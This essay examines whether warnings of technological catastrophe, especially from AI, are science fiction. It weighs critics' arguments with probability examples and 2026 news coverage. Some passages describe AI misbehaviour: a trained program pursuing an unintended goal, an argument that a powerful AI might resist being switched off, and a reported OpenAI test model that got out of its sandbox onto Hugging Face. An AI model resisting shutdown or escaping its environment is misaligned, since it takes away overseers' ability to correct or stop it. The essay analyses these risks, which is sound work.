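# Is Technological Catastrophe Science Fiction, and Can Money and Effort Prevent It?

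## What counts as a catastrophic technology risk

A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology, through accident, misuse or loss of control, kills a large part of humanity or does lasting damage on a comparable scale. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual examples. People who warn about one of these are often told either that the danger is science fiction or that nobody could do much about it anyway. These are separate objections, one about whether the danger is real and the other about whether people can reduce it.

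Suppose a company has bred a marine bacterium that digests plastic waste and wants to release it at sea. A few biologists warn that a mutated strain could also feed on plankton. Plankton are at the bottom of the ocean food chain, so fisheries would fail, and the biologists think the resulting famine could kill a billion people. Whether this danger is real enough to deserve attention depends on the bacterium, above all on how easily it mutates. A separate question is whether effort would reduce the danger, which depends on what people can do about it. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, base their method on much the same two questions, asking how big the risks are and which actions reduce them and by how much.

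Suppose tests in laboratory tanks produce the plankton-eating strain every few months, and engineers can make the bacterium depend on a nutrient the open sea lacks, so that escaped cells starve. The danger is then real, and effort reduces it. Now suppose the test results are the same, but a storage tank leaked last year and the bacterium already lives in every ocean. The danger is at least as real, but no safety rule will remove the bacterium from the oceans.

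Some natural risks are clearer examples of real dangers that nothing can reduce. Gamma-ray bursts are narrow beams of intense radiation, probably from exploding or colliding stars, and a close one could strip away much of the ozone layer. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) estimates, with great uncertainty, that a burst potentially strong enough to cause extinction occurs about once every 200 million years, and says that people could do little to prepare. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, mentions a more exotic possibility, that a collapse in the state of empty space began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment.

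If the bacterium would instead need six separate mutations at once before it could attack plankton, the danger is remote. Adding the nutrient dependence may still be sensible if it takes only a few weeks of laboratory work. If no such fix exists, the danger is also hard to reduce, and there is little to do beyond keeping it in mind.

Whether a danger is real and whether effort can prevent it are separate questions, except that effort cannot remove more risk than there is. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, no fix can lower its probability by more than one in a million. Within that limit, answering one question does not answer the other. A biologist can prove that mutation is common without showing that a fix exists, and an engineer's working fix does not prove that anyone needs it. The science-fiction objection, that a danger deserves no serious attention because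 it is speculative or belongs to stories, bears only on whether the danger is real.

### Catastrophic and existential

There is no agreed death toll at which a disaster becomes a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, according to Baum's review of the book (2009). Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set it at 5 billion deaths, 500 times as many. The plankton famine, with its billion deaths, would count as a catastrophe under the first definition but not the second. American law gives no figure. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Baum and Barrett call the numerical thresholds arbitrary. They are, but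 a stated threshold lets readers see whether two estimates concern the same kind of event.

Under Bostrom's standard definition, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or damage that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. The U.S. Code's definition is narrower and includes only extinction.

The wider definition exists because some outcomes short of extinction look about as bad. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists several: a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes permanent, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses a thought experiment to show the problem with counting only extinction. A totalitarian regime takes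 over the world, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage came when the regime took over.

The word "permanently" is also hard to apply. Suppose the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If humanity does later escape, it seems odd to have called the regime's arrival an existential catastrophe. But it seems just as odd not to call it one, since it is exactly the sort of event people would want to avoid. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe,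 and losing the last hope of escape later would count as a second one.

Most discussions classify catastrophes by whether humanity could recover from them. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, call this the key difference between existential catastrophes and the rest. Shulman and Thornley point out that a disaster is not existential if humanity recovers from it, even after many millennia. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 per cent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. The second estimate is much lower because it includes only wars from which humanity would never recover.

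The best-known reason for drawing this further line is Derek Parfit's. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future generations from existing. Baum and Barrett object that this argument assumes the surviving 1 per cent would recover. Greaves adds that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, depending on how they value people who do not yet exist.

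### Accident, misuse and loss of control

In an accident, people know roughly what could go wrong, try to avoid it, and fail. For example, the bacterium might escape through a cracked tank, or a faulty early-warning system might set off a nuclear war. In misuse, someone intends the harm, as when a terrorist group releases an engineered virus. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, gives the nuclear war and virus examples.

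Loss of control is harder to define. It happens when a technology keeps acting or spreading in ways its makers did not choose and can no longer stop, even if nothing breaks and nobody intends harm. The bacterium would qualify if the company released it as planned, with all the required permits, and it then evolved the ability to eat plankton.

Developers train an artificial intelligence system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, but the system may end up pursuing a goal they did not intend. Shulman and Thornley describe a program that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the program still played competently but headed for the right-hand end. This did no damage, because people could retrain the program or switch it off. Loss of control begins when people can no longer do either. Shulman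 and Thornley argue that a powerful enough system might learn to resist, since it would be unlikely to achieve its goal once switched off.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no separate category for loss of control. They sort dangers by what the people involved knew and intended, and they count an AI that kills humans to protect its objectives as an "unseen" risk, because no algorithm known when they wrote could behave that way. Once developers foresee the behaviour, it is no longer unseen, but it still does not much resemble a cracked tank. That is a good reason to give loss of control its own category.

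Accidents and misuse of this sort start with a small number of people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat harm that large populations cause together as a separate category. The people involved may not know they are causing harm, as with asbestos, or they may know but continue because each party gains from it.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives. No such event has ever happened, so its probability cannot be calculated from past cases. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats probability as a degree of confidence and uses a lottery to define the scale. On that scale, 1 in 1,000 is how confident a blindfolded person should be of drawing one particular coupon from a well-mixed basket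 of 1,000.

But 8 million deaths is not a possible outcome, because either nobody dies or everybody does. *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, by Beninson and Lindell, makes this point with figures from a German study of reactor safety. The accident they consider has a probability of about 2 in 100 billion per reactor per year and would expose the population to a total radiation dose of about 420 million man-rem (the sum of everyone's doses). Multiplying the two gives an expected dose of 0.008 man-rem, which they remark will never occur.

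Their arithmetic also shows that an average is reliable only when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely outcomes scatter, is small compared with the average. For a single event with a small probability *P*, the standard deviation is roughly 1/√*P* times the average, so for the 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction it is about 32 times the average. Human extinction can happen only once, but averages are much more reliable for events that repeat, such as road deaths. If a country has 10 million drivers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road this year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths and the standard deviation is about 32 deaths, or 3 per cent of the average. The actual toll will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100, so hospitals can plan for it.

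Some writers conclude that risk should not be described as probability times magnitude, the general definition in Baum's review. Kaplan and Garrick insist that risk is "probability and consequence", with the two numbers kept apart, because multiplying them equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Beninson and Lindell report that most authors would give consequences extra weight when probabilities are very low, for instance by raising the size of the loss to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths counts twice as heavily as 8 million certain deaths, although the plain product treats them as equal.

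Expected loss remains handy for putting a number on what an action achieves. Baum and Barrett take the probability of catastrophe without the action, subtract the probability with it, and divide by the cost. Here is the same subtraction for the four versions of the bacterium, with invented figures and a famine that kills a billion people:

| Version of the bacterium | Chance of famine without the effort | Chance with it | Cost | Expected deaths prevented |
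|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutates easily, fix works | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | 9 million |
| Mutates easily, already in every ocean | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | $50 million | 0 |
| Mutates rarely, fix works | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | 900 |
| Mutates rarely, no fix exists | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | 0 |

The bacterium that has already spread is ten thousand times more likely to cause a famine than the one that rarely mutates, but spending money to prevent that famine achieves nothing. For the bacterium that rarely mutates, the fix costs about $111 per expected death prevented. The US government considers it worth spending roughly $10 million to prevent one death, a figure known as the value of a statistical life.

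### Preventive effort and resilience

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk, which includes the chance that the danger causes harm. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner because the liner has better safeguards. Prevention means adding safeguards or removing the hazard before a catastrophe happens.

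Research is one form of it, and the company can run more tank tests to learn how the bacterium mutates. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness itself as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't. Safer design, such as the nutrient dependence, changes the technology itself. Rules and restraint change what people do with it. A regulator might require a licence, or insurance that makes the company pay for the damage it risks, or the company might drop the bacterium and collect the plastic with nets. Warning systems, such as buoys that sample the water around a trial bay, look for early signs of trouble. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that warnings have to reach the people who make the decisions.

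A measure that works against one route to catastrophe may do little against another. Bacteria made to depend on a supplied nutrient would starve if they leaked from a cracked tank, but a skilled saboteur could breed out that dependence. Background checks on staff might stop the saboteur but wouldn't prevent the leak.

Resilience is the ability to absorb a disaster and recover from it. Large grain stores would not make the bacterium any less likely to attack plankton, but fewer people would starve if it did. The Global Priorities Project counts the immediate response, survival through the aftermath and later rebuilding as parts of resilience, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat response separately and use "resilience" only for whatever keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. They write the probability of extinction as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a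 catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. With made-up values of 1/10, 1/5 and 1/20, *p* is 1 in 1,000. Prevention lowers *c* and resilience lowers *e*. Halving either one halves *p*, but one may cost less to halve than the other.

Warning systems can support either prevention or response. A buoy that detects the plankton-eating strain inside the trial bay, while it can still be contained, helps prevent the catastrophe. Once fish stocks have started to collapse, the same buoy can only guide the response. Some dangers cannot be prevented, but people can still build resilience to them. The Global Priorities Project sees little to be done about supervolcanoes, for example, beyond predicting eruptions better and building resilience, especially through foods that can be produced without sunlight. Similarly,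 once the strain has reached every ocean, nobody can remove it, but people can still stockpile grain.

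## What critics mean by calling a danger science fiction

A critic who calls a danger science fiction may mean that it resembles a film plot, that there is no evidence for it, that it needs a long chain of unlikely steps, or that earlier alarms of the same kind were false. These are all arguments that the danger is improbable. Other critics mean that the warning draws attention away from harms that are already happening, or that the people giving the warning profit from it. Someone could accept both of these objections and still think the catastrophe likely.

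Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, used five of these six arguments in 2026. In January he complained about a "science fiction narrative", although TechSpot reports that he also thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. In September he told the American broadcaster CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said of the AI executives who warn of disaster that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Days later, on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast, he called the existential fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him saying on the same podcast that a 10 per cent estimate was "not grounded on science" and that the forecasters' "track record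 is horrible".

Huang gave the 0 per cent figure in response to predictions of a catastrophe by 2030, so a person could agree with him and still expect one in 2040. It is also not always clear which danger he means. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, writes that in July Huang called the end of humanity through AI "complete nonsense". In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), which covers the July interview, Huang applies the phrase to the prediction that AI will destroy half of American jobs.

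### Four arguments about probability

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that some of the field's leading scientists had signed. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Four AI researchers replied in the magazine *Noema* that year. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, begin by calling the rise of a deadly superintelligence, an AI that outdoes people at almost any mental task, "a well-known Hollywood plotline". They do not rest their case on the resemblance, but a critic who did would argue like this:

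1. The danger resembles the plot of a film or novel.
2. Writers choose plots because they are exciting, whether or not they are likely.

Critics who call a danger science fiction may mean that it is probably imaginary because it appears in fiction. That conclusion can be false, since a writer may pick a danger that also exists.

The argument from missing evidence does not mention stories:

1. Nobody has observed the catastrophe or calculated its probability from data.
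2. People should treat a danger as negligible until somebody does.

Critics conclude that the danger is negligible for now. Klein had asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, who puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent. Huang answered that a number doesn't become scientific "just because it comes from a scientist". Hinton would not object much to that, since, as Scribner points out, he had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess". The two men agree that the estimate isn't scientific but disagree about whether that makes the danger negligible. Huang's own estimate of 0 per cent has no data behind it either, so missing data would disqualify it as well as Hinton's.

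The argument from a long chain is the main one in the *Noema* essay:

1. The catastrophe happens only if every one of several steps happens.
2. Each step is unlikely, or gives people a chance to stop the process.

Some critics mean that the catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Richards and colleagues argue from biology that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the environment. They say AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with electricity and chips. A superintelligence could do without people only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres, and people could intervene at each major step, which would serve as a "checkpoint". It could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have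 to build such weapons and hand over control. AI's energy use could alter the environment, but people decide whether to build more data centres. To the objection that an AI could manipulate people into doing these things for it, Richards and colleagues reply that the best defence is to work on the manipulation and fraud that AI already makes possible.

Richards and colleagues conclude that extinction by a superintelligence is very unlikely but "not an impossibility". They consider it unlikely partly because some of the necessary steps are hard, as slow progress in robotics shows, and partly because they expect people to notice trouble at a checkpoint and act. If so, the danger is small partly because of preventive effort, and their argument gives no reason to abandon that effort. They accept some of this, writing that people should do everything they can to stop any government that is building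 autonomous weapons of mass destruction. They also support some research on extinction risks, though not as a global priority.

Huang's remark about a horrible track record belongs to the argument from false alarms:

1. People gave similar warnings before, and the catastrophes did not happen.
2. The new warning is of the same kind as the old ones.

Some critics argue that earlier predictions were wrong and the new warning is like them, so it is probably false as well. The subheading of science writer Philip Ball's September column on the subject also states that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. The second premise, that the new warning is like the earlier predictions, is the weaker one, since a wrong forecast about when a product will arrive is not obviously comparable to a wrong forecast of extinction.

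### Distraction

A critic who calls the warnings a distraction need not deny the danger:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Warnings of a future catastrophe take some of them from harms that are already happening.
3. The present harms deserve them more.

Some critics who call a danger science fiction mean that warnings about it distract people from other problems and should get less attention. Suppose a fisheries ministry has twenty inspectors and moves five of them from oil spills to a plastic-eating bacterium. The ministry will probably miss some spills, so the complaint about distraction would be fair. But it wouldn't show that the bacterium is less dangerous, because moving inspectors doesn't change how often it mutates.

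The third premise does depend on probability. Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids, which have struck the Earth before and could end humanity. Governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also improbable, so the third premise depends on the argument from a long chain. A reader who thinks the chance is 10 per cent will reject the premise even if every warning does take attention from something else.

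They also argue that giving priority to preventing extinction may weaken work on known harms, but that work on known harms does not weaken protection against extinction. They give the example of a rule against publishing AI models openly, which might make it harder for an AI to spread beyond human control but could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies.

Critics commonly complain that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted at the start of the reply *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*,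 lists fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes as the dangers that need urgent laws. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who thinks that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen for these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

The most careful version of the argument is in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where Swoboda, Uuk and five other philosophers (2025) reconstruct it from newspapers, blogs and interviews. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts people from the real harms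 of today's AI. If both premises are true, then talk of existential risk distracts people from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment certainly rose, with funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, growing almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have long been prominent in the policy of other industries too, and their wealth and power are enough to explain it. Companies are also said to steer discussion towards the future, but Google took an image generator offline in early 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, which suggests that it cared about present embarrassments. California's governor,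 Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They also reject the second premise as stated, because attention to one risk can increase attention to another. They concede that some distraction is possible, but find the argument as a whole largely unsupported. That seems right, although their evidence is a few examples from before the surge of extinction coverage in September 2026. One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so readers may want evidence from other sources.

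*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in all and with hypotheses registered in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

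The extinction headlines did affect people. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
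|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The *p*-values measure how easily chance alone could produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The only rating that fell was how serious people thought present harms would be. The *p*-value for that fall was just above 0.05, and in the larger repeat the rating rose slightly. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely.

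So reading about extinction does not seem to make people worry less about present harms, at least right after seeing a few headlines. It could still change what institutions do, because a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose between risks, while a person filling in a survey can rate them all highly. A review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. Some measures avoid this choice because they would reduce both present and future dangers. Richards and colleagues agree, for instance, that nobody should put an autonomous AI in the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

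### Motive

The last argument is about the people who give the warning:

1. They gain if others believe them.
2. People often exaggerate claims that bring them money or influence.

Calling a danger science fiction can mean that people warn of it for their own gain, and that it is therefore not real. Critics disagree about what the gain is. Ball suggests that alarm can help sell a technology, because one able to destroy civilisation must be very powerful. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalypse is a "marketing scheme" for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Huang said in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", and in September that they wanted relief from existing laws.

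An interest of this kind does make a person's warning weaker evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the plastic-eating bacterium is dangerous. An independent biologist would give a warning in 90 per cent of cases where the danger was real and in 10 per cent of cases where it was not, so hearing that warning should raise their estimate to 50 per cent. A biologist who sells a safer strain would give it in 90 per cent of the real cases but also in 60 per cent of the others, so the seller's warning should raise their estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the seller would give the warning whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It should fall below 10 per cent only if the seller is more likely to give the warning when there is no danger than when there is one.

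All this applies to testimony, where listeners have only the speaker's word. If the seller publishes results from laboratory tanks, a rival can repeat the tests, and once the rival gets the same results, the seller's income no longer matters. Anybody can also examine the premises of Shulman and Thornley's argument that a powerful AI might resist being switched off, and any fault in it would be there whatever the person making it earned.

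Many of the 2026 warnings reached the public as testimony. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes how the September debate began. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Ball objects that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from, because they assumed that people who build a technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". This is a good objection to taking Hubinger's figure on trust, since building AI systems teaches people a lot about how the systems behave but gives them no practice at estimating the chance of extinction.

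Ball presents the danger as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", and thinks the real reply to it concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. His September column discusses an OpenAI model that, while being tested, got out of its supposedly sealed environment and into Hugging Face, an online data platform. News reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards were off and that the engineers had inadvertently left a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, the episode was an accident for which a company was responsible, and calling the model "rogue" puts the blame on the machine. That matters for deciding who should answer for the damage, but it doesn't settle how likely a worse accident is.

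Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, and Richards and colleagues say much the same of most researchers who raise the alarm. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Hong reports that President Trump calls the whole idea "a HOAX", but a hoax requires somebody who knows that the story is false. Huang was more generous in May, when he said that people who warned of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful, according to Ma (2026).

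By September he had changed his mind, without having learned what the warners stood to gain. He said that the warnings made no sense to him, "so" there must be ulterior reasons, and then that he did not know what the motives were. He was inferring the motives from his belief that the warnings are wrong, so the motives cannot be evidence for that belief.

A seller who denies a danger warrants as much scepticism as one who advertises it. In the bacterium example, an independent biologist's assurance that the strain is safe should lower the chance that it is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The same assurance from a company spokesman who would call a dangerous strain safe 60 per cent of the time should lower it only to about 7 per cent. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically minimised risks rather than exaggerating them.

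Huang has an interest of this kind because, as Hong remarks, developing AI at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips. Huang has also suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to bring business to the cybersecurity industry. On 28 September, a week after Hong's report of the CBS interview, Nvidia launched a product for keeping AI agents from going rogue.

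## Whether resemblance to fiction says anything about probability

A danger's appearance in films and novels is evidence about whether it is real only if writers use real dangers more often, or less often, than imaginary ones. Suppose scientists have proposed 1,000 dangers, including the plastic-eating bacterium, and 100 of them are real. With nothing else to go on, the bacterium has a 10 per cent chance of being one of the real ones. Then a studio releases a film about it. What the film does to that 10 per cent depends on how writers choose their plots:

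| Share of dangers that writers use | Real dangers with a film | Imaginary dangers with a film | Chance that a filmed danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the real, 40% of the imaginary | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| 20% of the real, 40% of the imaginary | 20 | 360 | 5% |
| 60% of the real, 30% of the imaginary | 60 | 270 | 18% |

If writers use real and imaginary dangers at the same rate, a danger's appearance in a film doesn't change the probability that it is real. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the film are the odds before it, multiplied by the share of real dangers that appear in films and divided by the share of imaginary ones that do. For the film to lower the probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, writers would have to use imaginary dangers at eleven times the rate of real ones. That is hard to believe, since many films are about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, and H. G. Wells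 put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. But nobody can calculate the true ratio, because any list of imaginary dangers would be arbitrary.

Direct evidence, such as tank tests showing how often the bacterium mutates, also makes the film redundant unless the screenwriter knew something the tests missed.

### Good stories and absurd ones

A film can change what people find believable even if it is no evidence. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom asks readers to suppose that films, television and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic. Scenarios that make good entertainment would then seem more probable than they are, which he calls good-story bias. Film-makers seldom show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", though it may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robot warriors. Readers who correct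 for the bias should think the robot war less likely and the sudden extinction more likely. Bostrom adds that the correction might raise their estimate of the total probability of an existential catastrophe. He does not measure the bias, so his argument is a reason to distrust intuitions but doesn't show how much to adjust them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, describes the related mistake of treating a story as a past case. For example, someone mentions building a very smart AI, and a listener asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The listener doesn't believe the film but still reasons from it as they would from history. Yudkowsky allows that a novelist's choices can carry some weight as the opinion of someone who has thought about the future, but the novelist may have made them for other reasons.

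He also points out that stories have no probability distributions. A novelist has to decide which weapon the hero is carrying, whereas a forecaster can give one outcome 30 per cent and another 20 per cent, or admit to not knowing.

Each decision of that kind makes the plot less probable. Suppose the bacterium has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a famine. In the film, a hurricane breaks open the tank and a disgraced biologist gives the first warning. If there are five such details, each with an independent 1 in 2 chance of being part of a real famine, the exact plot has a probability of 1 in 3,200. A critic would be right to call it far-fetched, but ruling it out lowers the chance of famine only from 1 per cent to about 0.97 per cent. The famine requires a mutation, but it could happen without the hurricane or the other details.

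Good-story bias and reasoning from fictional evidence make vivid scenarios seem too likely, while dismissing a claim because it sounds absurd makes a scenario seem too unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans, and thinks no further about it. The post quotes Yudkowsky's account of three situations in which this reaction misleads people. They may know the underlying laws, which can show that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. They may have abstract evidence, such as a statistical study, that contradicts a familiar rule. Or the world may be changing, so that what looks normal now is a poor guide to what will look normal in fifty years. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly over his "absurd" promise that radio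 would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers achieved two years later.

People remember such stories because the absurd claim came true, but most absurd claims don't. Sounding absurd is therefore some evidence against a prediction, though critics can easily give it too much weight. Suppose one in ten absurd-sounding predictions comes true, and a critic gives each a 1 per cent chance. The critic will look right nine times out of ten while underestimating the probability tenfold.

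### Whether the technical arguments borrow from fiction

A better argument for the critics is that researchers who warn of catastrophe may have taken their assumptions from fiction. If novelists invented the machine that wants power, and researchers absorbed the idea as teenagers, then the researchers' fears are not independent evidence for it. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, makes this case in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He writes that several generations of scientists and engineers took ideas from authors such as Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. He thinks this can turn certain concepts into accepted wisdom, whether or not they are valid, and crowd out the alternatives.

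Grba's main example is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Grba reads as assuming that any intelligent agent will tend to dominate others, as evolved animals do. He sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would come up with domination on its own and make it its ultimate purpose. He also complains that Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world without explaining how one would come to exist.

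But a machine could be dangerous without valuing power for its own sake. In Grba's own summary of *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people lose control because of the machines' "simplistic reasoning mechanisms" and not their "intrinsic will to power". Bostrom's 2002 paper describes the danger in one sentence, in which a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it. Shulman and Thornley also argue without a story that a powerful system might resist being switched off, and in their argument power is only a means to the system's goal. Critics can still argue that trained systems don't pursue goals consistently enough to resist, or ask, as Grba does, how such a powerful system would come to exist. The strength of these objections doesn't depend on whether the danger resembles fiction.

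Grba may still be right that fiction influences which arguments researchers examine. Yudkowsky, who takes the danger seriously, similarly worries that remembered stories stop people from using their own imaginations. If so, the remedy is to look for dangers missing from fiction as well as checking the familiar ones.

### *WarGames* and *The Cobra Event*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into a computer at NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next night, according to Fred Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). On 8 June, according to MEL Magazine, Reagan described the plot to a room of cabinet members and congressmen, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really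 happen. The reply came a week later, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In 1984 the White House issued NSDD-145, its first directive on hacking according to Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016).

These accounts agree, but nearly all of them draw on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so their agreement adds little evidence. Warnings also predated the film. FindLaw notes that a few scientists had worried about computer security since the early days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence was already exploiting similar holes in Russia and China. BRG's *Nervous System* adds that people inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been warning of the threat for some time. The film's contribution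 seems to have been getting the president's attention, and the government might have acted later without it. The directive didn't last long. Members of Congress objected to the powers it gave the NSA, and a 1987 law limited the agency's control to military computers.

The plot was realistic partly because the film-makers had checked it. According to FindLaw, they learned that the military kept its computers connected to public telephone lines because officers wanted to work from home at weekends. Writers who check their plots are more likely to choose real dangers, as in the last row of the table. Even so, Reagan used the film only as a reason to ask, and Vessey based his answer on an investigation of the actual computers.

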